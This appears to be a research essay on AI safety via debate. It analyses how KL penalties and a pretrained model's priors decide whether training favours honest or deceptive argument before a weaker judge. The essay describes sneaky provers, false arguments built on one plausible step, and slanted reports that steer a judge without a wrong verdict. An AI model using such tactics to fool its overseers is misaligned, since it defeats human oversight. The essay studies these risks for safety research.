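# The KL cost of rare strategies, and whether honest or deceptive argument is easier to reach from a pretrained model

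## Debaters, base models and the KL penalty

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two language models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward for training. The debaters start as models of human text, and developers often apply a penalty to the reward that grows as the models move away from that start. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Human writing contains plenty of both careful argument and skilful misdirection, but one may be much closer to the starting model than the other. The questions are how much divergence it takes to turn a rare way of arguing into the usual one, and whether honest argument or subtle deception requires less.

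### Debate and prover-verifier training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so an agent earns reward only at the other's expense. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the exchange stops, rather than every consideration about where to go.

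The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They also hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would get close to optimal play. Both ideas concern where training ends up if it goes well. They don't address where the agents start or how large a KL penalty they incur by moving away from that starting point.

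Current experiments use a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts to give one model two roles. As "Alice" it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it writes a short critique of the solution. A smaller model, which is never updated during training, acts as the judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The experimenters don't use the correct answers to set the reward, only to check afterwards which wrong answers the judge accepted.

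Only Alice's first answer is used in deployment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. They accept that Bob may lie, provided that Alice's answers are correct. They include Bob because convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

How much an opponent helps seems to depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but its results for weaker AI judges cast doubt on whether debate helps them.

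In prover-verifier training, one model, the prover, has no opponent and must convince a checker, the verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They randomly prompted a single prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, provided they were correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using data that included earlier provers' solutions.

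In this set-up, the sneaky prover is rewarded for being wrong, whereas a debater is rewarded for winning and may end up honest or deceptive, depending on which strategy wins more often and which is easier to reach.

### What the starting model already contains

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, with no training on reward. Its training text includes proofs, referee reports and patient corrections of other people's mistakes, as well as advertising copy, propaganda and confident proofs of false theorems. A good predictor must be able to continue all of these. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists dishonesty, offensiveness and social bias among the features of training data that show up in the outputs of large language models.

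Few debaters or provers start reinforcement learning as base models. Kenton and colleagues trained a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses). Kirchner and colleagues first tuned theirs lightly on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations, which presumably made careful derivation more common before reinforcement learning began. Developers measure distance from a fixed model called the reference policy. It can be either the base model or a fine-tuned version of it, and a strategy's KL cost can depend heavily on which one they use.

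The running example is a debater that must defend an answer to a hard competition problem before a judge who could not solve it. The debater can argue honestly by giving a rigorous argument for the answer its best reasoning supports, with every step open to checking. It can also give a plausible but false argument, which reaches a wrong answer through a step that looks routine, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero or asserting that a pattern in the first five numbers holds for all numbers. The false argument is deceptive if the model produces it in order to mislead, or if training selected it because it misleads.

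Each of these is a strategy, meaning a set of responses that argue in the same way, even if their wording differs. A strategy's prior probability is the share of the reference policy's responses that belong to it. On a hard problem both prior probabilities may well be small, since most attempts are muddled rather than rigorous or artful. If the judge accepts both kinds of argument equally often, its verdicts don't favor either one. Which one the trained model uses more then depends on their prior probabilities and on any penalty the developers put on moving away from them.

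### Why developers charge for distance, and how they measure it

Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty as early as 2017, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopted it for training language models on human judgements. They trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and expected that maximising a sentiment score without constraint would produce incoherent text. The raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also encouraged varied output and kept the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward was reasonably accurate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, add another reason for the penalty, which is to prevent forgetting, where a model loses earlier abilities as it gains new ones.

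Korbak and colleagues also point out that even a perfect reward would cause trouble without the KL penalty. The policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on the few that tie for best. With the penalty, training behaves more like updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the divergence on a given question is

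$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses $y$ drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability of $y$ divided by the reference policy's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

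Suppose that the reference policy answers the competition problem with a rigorous argument 1% of the time and with something else 99% of the time. After training the split is even, and within each group the relative frequencies have not changed. Half of the draws are now rigorous arguments, which have become 50 times more probable, and the logarithm of 50 is 3.91. The other half have become about half as probable as before, with a logarithm of −0.68. The average is 1.61 nats. (Had rigorous argument taken over completely, the figure would be the logarithm of 100, or 4.61.)

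The same change comes to 0.64 nats if we average over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained model's. The version in the formula penalizes the trained model for what it now produces, and hardly at all for what it has stopped producing. A model that drops a 1% strategy altogether incurs a penalty of only 0.01 nats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as applying when the model raises the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave a response zero probability, the penalty for producing it would be infinite. Theoretical work often rules this out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, assumes that the base model gives every possible response some probability, which makes the penalty for a rare strategy large but finite.

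A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. Nobody can compute the exact total because there are far too many possible responses, so trainers estimate it from the responses the model produces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues with each token.

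The total KL, rather than the per-token average, is the figure to compare with the 1.61 nats above, because a way of arguing is a property of the whole response. The per-token average is hard to interpret without knowing the length. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, which is a third of a nat per token. Over a 2,000-token proof, the same 8 nats would average 0.004 per token, and the two models would be hard to tell apart on most individual tokens.

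### A price or a ceiling

Developers can limit divergence with a KL penalty or a KL budget. With a penalty, the trainer subtracts β from the reward for every nat of divergence, so how far the model moves depends on how much reward it can gain. A budget caps the total divergence, and the model may move up to that cap for any gain, however slight.

A debater's reward runs from 0 to 1, so β sets a rough limit on how far the best policy can move from the base model. If β is 0.05 per nat of total divergence, the limit is 20 nats, because beyond that the penalty exceeds the reward for a certain win. If β is 0.01, the limit is 100 nats. Both are well above the 4.61 nats it takes to go from using a strategy 1% of the time to always using it.

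The conversion is only rough, because a published β is not always the actual rate at which training trades reward against divergence. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others drawn for the same question, usually places the penalty in the loss function rather than in the reward. Shah and colleagues found that the resulting updates do not follow the gradient of the whole-response divergence. Even when the penalty is implemented correctly, β does not determine how far a particular run moves from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β and different random seeds finish at quite different divergences. To keep the divergence close to a target, they used a controller that raised β when the measured value was above the target and lowered it when the value was below, by at most 2% per update.

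### KL control in current practice

Adaptive controllers later stopped being the standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports the best human ratings at a KL coefficient (β) of about 0.01 to 0.02, with poor results at both 0 and 2. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training after pretraining, practice later moved to a small fixed β (the open-instruct code base uses 0.05), and then to no KL term for many models that learn to reason from automatically checked answers.

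The reasons for dropping the KL penalty vary. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength differs by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. In TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero. *CoTrace* (2026) shares the core of its algorithm with TMax but keeps the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01.

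Many of these recipes still limit how far each step can move the model from the version that generated the latest batch of responses, but they don't limit how far it can move from its starting point over thousands of steps.

Lambert's general explanation for the trend is that automatically checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. But a debate judge, unlike an answer checker, has blind spots that a debater can learn to exploit, so the case for going without a KL penalty applies poorly to debate. Kirchner and colleagues, whose provers were also scored by a fallible model, kept a small penalty.

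The starting model still matters when the KL coefficient is zero. Lambert points to evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, even with no penalty. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy without KL regularisation collapses onto whichever valid strategies had the largest initial probability.

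The designers of a debate would therefore have to choose a tight KL budget deliberately, because most current recipes would not supply one by default. If they do, the debater with the competition problem can change how it argues only as far as the budget allows, which may be far enough to reach the rigorous argument, the plausible false one, both or neither. A strategy is *within budget* if the model could use it most of the time without exceeding the KL budget. It is *findable* if training samples it often enough to reinforce it. A strategy can easily be within budget without being findable.

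## Theory: what it costs to make a rare strategy common

Suppose the reference policy gives a rigorous argument for the competition problem once in a thousand attempts, and the developers want the trained model to do so half the time. Many trained models would meet this target. One might recite the same memorised proof in half of its responses, while another might produce varied proofs in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Their KL divergences from the reference policy differ enormously. To find out whether a model can meet the target within a given KL limit, we need the smallest divergence among all the models that meet it.

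### The smallest divergence for a given share

Write $p$ for the strategy's prior probability and $q$ for its share of the trained model's responses. Any response $y$ in the strategy has probability $\pi(y) = q\,\pi_S(y)$ under the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = p\,\pi_{\text{ref},S}(y)$ under the reference policy, where the subscript $S$ marks the distribution of responses within the strategy. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore $\log(q/p)$ plus a term for how the two models differ within the strategy. The same goes for the responses outside it, marked $N$. Averaging over the trained model's outputs gives

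$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},S}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},N}).$$

This is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) describes the rule as comparing two distributions first on one variable, then on a second variable given the first. Here the first variable is whether a response belongs to the strategy, and the second is which response it is.

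The last two terms can't be negative, so the first two give the minimum:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

A model attains this minimum KL divergence by multiplying the probability of every rigorous argument by $q/p$ and that of everything else by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, which leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The 1.61 nats calculated earlier for going from 1% to 50% is the KL divergence for this change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the same expression for responses that pass or fail a check, and proves that no other policy with the same pass rate is closer to the base model.

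At $q = 1$ the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$. Drawing responses from the reference policy and discarding them until a rigorous one appears gives exactly this divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes $1/p$ draws on average, and that the divergence can be estimated by counting draws. If the first success comes on draw $M$, the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(M-1)$ averages exactly $\log(1/p)$, so the estimate doesn't require computing the probability of any response.

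The table gives the minimum in nats for several priors.

| Prior probability $p$ | Share $q$ = 0.5 | Share $q$ = 0.9 | Share $q$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

The KL divergence needed to make a strategy common grows slowly as the strategy gets rarer. When $p$ is small, the minimum is close to $q\log(1/p)$, less a correction of at most 0.69 nats, so making a strategy ten times rarer adds only about 1.15 nats to the minimum for a half share and 2.3 to the minimum for a full one. A strategy that appears once in a million responses takes twice as many nats to adopt completely as one that appears once in a thousand. With only 1 nat, a model can go from rigorous argument in 0.1% of its responses to about 22%.

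The formula also gives a lower bound on a strategy's prior probability. If a trained model argues rigorously half the time and its measured divergence is 3 nats, the prior probability of rigorous argument must have been at least about 1 in 1,600, because a rarer strategy would have needed a larger divergence to become that common.

All of this applies to one question at a time, and averaging the priors across questions before taking the logarithm underestimates the average KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy argues rigorously 2% of the time on half of the questions and once in a million on the other half. The average prior is 1%, which suggests that making the policy always argue rigorously requires 4.6 nats. The actual average is 8.9 nats, because each hard question requires 13.8. Debate is meant for hard questions, so using priors measured on easy ones will underestimate the KL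 divergence needed for rigorous argument.

### The price of a strategy and the price of a text

The probability $p$ of a strategy sums over every wording, order of steps and choice of notation, so it is far higher than the probability of any one text. If the reference policy gives each token of a 2,000-token proof a probability of 80%, the whole proof has a probability of about $e^{-446}$, and training a model to recite it every time would require a KL divergence of about 446 nats. If one response in a thousand is a rigorous proof of some kind, training the model to always give a rigorous proof requires only about 6.9 nats. A particular brilliant argument can therefore have a tiny probability even when a model can easily be trained to argue brilliantly.

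*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a toy example with five possible responses, three of them valid. The base model gives the valid responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, which sum to 0.5. A model that gives only valid responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model. A model that always gives the first valid response also produces only valid responses, but its KL divergence is 2.30 nats.

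Real training may well end up closer to the second model. A language model can easily memorise a single sequence, since it only has to favour one token at each position. Keeping all valid responses in proportion is harder, because the model has to coordinate its choices at every branching point. The paper tests this on three-token sequences, which are valid if the first and last tokens match, using a policy too simple to carry the first token forward to the third position. At β = 0.1, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. A policy with enough capacity still collapsed when β was small, but the collapse was much less severe if training started from the solution at a moderate β.

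This demonstration has only 27 possible sequences, and how far it carries over to large models is an open question. Still, a high measured divergence is weak evidence that a debater's strategy was rare. A debater that ends up 30 nats from its reference policy may have adopted a strategy that required only 7 nats, with the rest of the divergence coming from the loss of most of its variety.

### Where in the response the cost falls

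The chain rule also splits the divergence by token. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Each term compares the two models' predictions for the next token, given what the trained model has already written. If the reference policy, handed that same text, would carry on in the same way, the term is zero.

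Suppose the reference policy opens with a careful case-by-case plan 1% of the time. The argument then has twenty steps, and at each one the reference policy stays rigorous with probability 90%. A model trained to argue rigorously every time has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 6.7 nats, with 4.6 from the opening and about 0.1 from each step. If the reference policy always stayed rigorous after a careful opening, only the opening would add to the divergence, and the total would be 4.6 nats.

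Safety training is a real example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests diverge from their untrained counterparts mostly in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the base model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far. Once a refusal has begun, the base model completes it by itself, so training has little left to change. Beyond refusals, *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses also diverged from its reference model mostly in the early tokens.

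However, the KL divergence need not come at the beginning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions grew during the assessment, peaked near the decision token, and then faded. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the responses to safety questions. A base model presumably would not have kept up that reasoning on its own.

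Mathematical reasoning is closer to the running example. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The next-token predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for the version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the other. Differences were largest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. When the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's as it wrote, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

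These results fit the idea that training mostly changes a few decisions, while the text that carries them out stays close to what the base model would produce. They don't give the KL divergence, because the team measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any token. The number of changed tokens is also a poor guide to the KL divergence. Raising one token's probability from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8 nats, more than the 10.5 nats added by raising a hundred tokens from 90% to certainty.

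That qualifies an argument in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The paper argues that a per-token penalty favours changing the final answer over changing the reasoning, because deviations at many steps add up while the answer takes only a few tokens. This holds if the reference policy finds the new answer reasonably plausible after the old reasoning. If the reasoning points firmly to 12, writing 15 at the end also incurs a large penalty. The worry still applies to a debater, since a judge who checks only the conclusion gives the debater no reason to accept the penalty for better reasoning.

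### What a penalty does to the strategies

Under a penalty, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If verdicts vary from one reading to the next, $r(y)$ is their average for that response. To see why the formula is right, take its logarithm, solve for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

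$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof along these lines that needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Multiplying probabilities by an exponential like this is called exponential tilting. According to Dymetman, physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it by the mid-2000s, before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Capping the divergence leads to the same family of policies. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the problem of maximising reward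 under such a cap, and the solution is again a tilted distribution, with the cap determining the strength of the tilt.

The formula has exactly the form of Bayes' rule, with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues introduce an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability given a response $y$ is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. They assume rewards are negative so that this is a valid probability. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because $Z$ absorbs it. The tilted policy is then the reference policy updated on that event. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response against another by 2.72. At β = 0.01, the same advantage multiplies them by about 22,000. A smaller β therefore treats the judge's verdicts as stronger evidence, though they are evidence of what the judge rewards, which may not be what is true.

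Now let honest argument have prior probability $p_H$ and a constant reward $r_H$, and deceptive argument $p_D$ and $r_D$. After training, their shares $q_H$ and $q_D$ stand in the ratio

$$\frac{q_H}{q_D} = \frac{p_H}{p_D}\,e^{(r_H-r_D)/\beta},$$

and they are equally common when

$$r_H - r_D = \beta\log\frac{p_D}{p_H}.$$

If the prior probabilities are, for illustration, 0.0001 for honest argument and 0.01 for deceptive argument, the log ratio is 4.6 nats. To become as common as deceptive argument, honest argument must then score 0.46 more at β = 0.1 and 0.046 more at β = 0.01. If the reward is the probability of winning over the judge and deceptive argument wins half the time, honest argument must win 96% of the time at β = 0.1 and just under 55% at β = 0.01. When β is above about 0.22, the required gap is larger than 1, and no judge could make the two equally common because win probabilities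 can't differ by more than 1.

Honest and deceptive argument can be equally common in the trained model while most of its responses are still muddled. The other 99% of the reference policy's responses to this problem are muddled. Suppose that a muddled argument wins 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, with honest argument winning 96% of the time and deceptive argument 50%, each makes up only about 14% of the trained model's responses, and muddled arguments make up 71%. At β = 0.01, muddled arguments almost disappear, and honest argument needs to win only 55% of the time to be as common as deceptive argument still winning 50%.

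Rewards usually vary within a strategy, so its average reward can be a poor guide to how much tilting amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that tilting makes a behaviour more frequent when its presence correlates positively, across the reference policy's responses, with the exponential of the scaled reward. The exponential gives great weight to the best responses. For example, a steady strategy might always score 0.6, while an erratic one scores 1 on 10% of attempts and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.55. At β = 1, tilting amplifies the steady strategy slightly more. At β = 0.1, it amplifies the erratic one almost six times as much, because the few high scores dominate the average of the exponential. So if a small share of false arguments fools the judge nearly every time, a loose KL penalty will favour deception even though most deceptive attempts score badly.

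### How far β lets a strategy move

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The same bound therefore applies to the odds of a whole strategy against everything else. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a strategy rarer than about 1 in 22,000 before training cannot reach half of the trained model's responses. At β = 0.05 the threshold is about 1 in 485 million.

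A strategy reaches these limits only if it always wins and every other response always loses. A smaller advantage increases its probability much less. Suppose rigorous arguments win 70% of the time and all other responses win 50%. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of rigorous arguments rise by 2, a factor of 7.4 in the odds, so they can reach half of all responses only if they already make up at least 12% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.01, the same advantage can bring a strategy with a prior of 1 in 485 million to half. When the judge is only somewhat better than chance at telling rigorous arguments from other responses, the choice of β can matter far more than a tenfold difference in the prior.

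The effect of a given β also depends on the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates the β at which 90% of responses pass a yes-or-no check. It is 0.45 if half of the base model's responses already pass, and 0.23 if a tenth do. For a strategy that has a prior of 0.001 and always wins, while all other responses lose, it would be 0.11. The paper recommends choosing the target share and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of the prior.

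The $1/\beta$ limit assumes that training uses the rewards as they are, and GRPO usually rescales them, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, solved an idealised version for rewards of 0 or 1. If a fraction $s$ of the current model's responses succeed, the next update sets the log-odds of success above the reference policy's by

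$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{s(1-s)+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is about 0.5 at most, so the shift is at least about $2/\beta$, and when only 1% of responses succeed it is close to $10/\beta$. A β of 0.1 with rescaled rewards is thus a much looser anchor than the same figure without rescaling. Anyone who wants to read a strategy's limit off a published β has to know which of the two the trainers used.

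Any KL penalty, however small, prevents a strategy from reaching a 100% share. The total penalty at 100% is finite, but the rate at which it increases grows without bound as the share approaches that point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy reward. If the errors are bad enough to favour wrong answers on balance, training without a penalty drives the share of wrong answers to 100%. Adding the KL term pulls the log-odds back towards their original value, so any positive β keeps the share below 100%. With a small β, however, it may still reach 99.9%.

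### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling offers a way of making a strategy common without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use it as a yardstick for reinforcement learning, and for years many of them took its divergence from the reference policy to be exactly

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

We can derive this by giving each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores below it. Ranks under the reference policy are uniformly distributed, so the highest of $n$ ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over that density is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

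The calculation assumes that no two draws are identical or receive the same score. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and one is better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returned the better one, it would be only 0.69 nats from the reference policy, yet the formula grows without limit as $n$ rises. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the $n$ draws are very unlikely to include the same one twice. Long proofs easily meet that condition, but ties still occur if a judge gives many different proofs the same score.

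If rigorous argument has a prior of 0.001, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws is rigorous is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches one half at 693 draws. For that many draws, the formula gives a divergence of 5.5 nats, while the minimum needed to reach one half is 2.8. The actual divergence depends on the judge. If the judge gives every rigorous argument a 1 and everything else a 0, and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the procedure changes only how often rigorous argument appears, and the divergence is 2.8 nats. If the judge ranks every response separately, with the rigorous ones on top, the divergence is 5.5 nats. The extra 2.8 nats come from the judge's preferences among rigorous arguments, and among the other responses when no rigorous one turns up. These might be preferences for brevity or a confident tone.

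A softer version chooses among the $n$ draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for rewards between 0 and 1 its divergence is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\beta$, the same upper limit that β places on a strategy's log-odds. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that soft best-of-n converges to the tilted policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. By this bound, about 55,000 draws are enough to come within 0.1 nats of the tilted policy at β = 0.1. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee for a given $n$. In the paper's example with three possible responses, it earned visibly less reward than the best policy at the same divergence until $n$ was around 50.

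Published comparisons that use the old formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-n moves from its reference policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that its real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as those comparisons suggest. The error could also mislead people designing a debate. If they limited divergence to 4 nats and the formula gave 5.5, they would conclude that the model can't argue rigorously half the time, when doing so actually takes less than 3 nats.

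## Theory: whether honest or deceptive argument costs less

The formulas give the KL cost of honest and deceptive argument once we know how often the reference policy produces each, but they don't determine which is more common. Several theoretical arguments bear on that, and they conflict. Some concern a strategy's prior probability, which sets its KL cost. Others concern the judge, whose verdicts determine whether the strategy is worth that cost. The two are easy to confuse, but lying could be common in the reference policy even if liars always lost debates.

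### Lies, slanted truths and mistakes

A debater can mislead a judge in several ways, which probably differ widely in KL cost. A crude lie, such as calling 91 prime, is easy to refute because anyone can divide 91 by 7. Subtle deception is harder to catch and may contain no false sentences. The debater with the competition problem could work through the easy cases in detail and mention the awkward one in passing, so that the judge assumes it works the same way. A debater can also mislead the judge by honest mistake, when it reasons as well as it can and gets the answer wrong.

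Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that debate experiments usually treat any defence of the wrong answer as a lie, even though a debater lies only if it disbelieves what it argues. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, repeated and rephrased each question to see whether the answers changed, and kept the 145 on which every model held a steady position. In debates judged by a weaker model, all four were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had already taken. However, when another model compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the questions had no correct answers and that their test of belief was weak, so the study provides only slight evidence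 that insincere argument is harder.

KL divergence depends on how likely the model is to write a text, not on why it writes it. If the reference policy makes a certain persuasive mistake in 3% of its responses, a debater can make it in every response with a KL divergence of 3.5 nats, whether or not the mistake is deliberate. If training reinforces the mistake because it wins, training has selected a deceptive argument, even though every instance in the reference policy was sincere. The prior probability of deceptive argument on a hard problem should therefore include every ordinary error that would fool the judge. Such errors are presumably much more common than deliberate attempts to mislead, and they may be the route to deception that requires the least KL divergence.

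### Why deception might be cheap

A false argument may need only one unusual step. Suppose a rigorous solution to the competition problem takes five steps, and the reference policy takes each one with probability 0.1, given the steps before it. The solution then has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, and always producing it requires a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from the reference policy. A false premise with probability 0.01 requires only 4.6 nats, and the rest of the argument adds almost nothing if the reference policy would continue fluently from that premise to the wrong answer. There may also be many such premises, and ten of them, each with probability 0.01, would reduce the divergence to 2.3 nats if the debater can use any of them.

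This comparison assumes that rigour stays rare at every step, but a text that opens like a careful proof often continues like one. If the first step has probability 0.1 and each of the other four has probability 0.5, the honest argument has a KL cost of 5.1 nats. If the later steps have probability 0.9, the total is 2.7 nats, which is less than for the single false premise. Whether a careful opening makes the later steps more likely depends on why they are uncommon. If the reference policy usually writes in a sloppy style, one change of style at the beginning may be enough for all five steps, but if the steps require ideas that the model rarely has, a careful opening won't supply them.

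Slanting a true account can require even less KL divergence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any of them. Small biases in the reports don't affect who wins, but they can convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information grows with the square of the bias and in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict in the paper's model remains correct, so the biases can steer the judge without making a wrong answer win.

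The KL cost of a small slant also grows with the square of its size. Suppose a debater makes 100 independent choices between a neutral phrase and a slanted one, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The total KL cost is 0.5 nats if the debater picks the slanted phrase 55% of the time, 8.2 nats if it does so 70% of the time, and 69 nats if it always does. In practice the choices aren't independent, because a text that begins as a sales pitch usually continues as one. A thoroughly slanted argument might therefore have a KL cost only a little higher than that of its opening.

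The blog post *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* concludes that a model which becomes deceitful during fine-tuning has most likely repurposed behaviours it learned in pretraining. A base model has already learned to imitate deceit from millions of human examples, and reinforcement learning can reuse that ability. If training had to build deceit from nothing, honesty would be much easier to learn, because a deceiver has to invent plausible lies, anticipate what the listener will think, and keep a false account consistent while remembering the true one. The same reasoning applies to expert argument, which is also complicated and also present in the pretraining text. The KL cost depends on how often the reference policy produces each kind of argument on the question at hand, however hard it was to learn.

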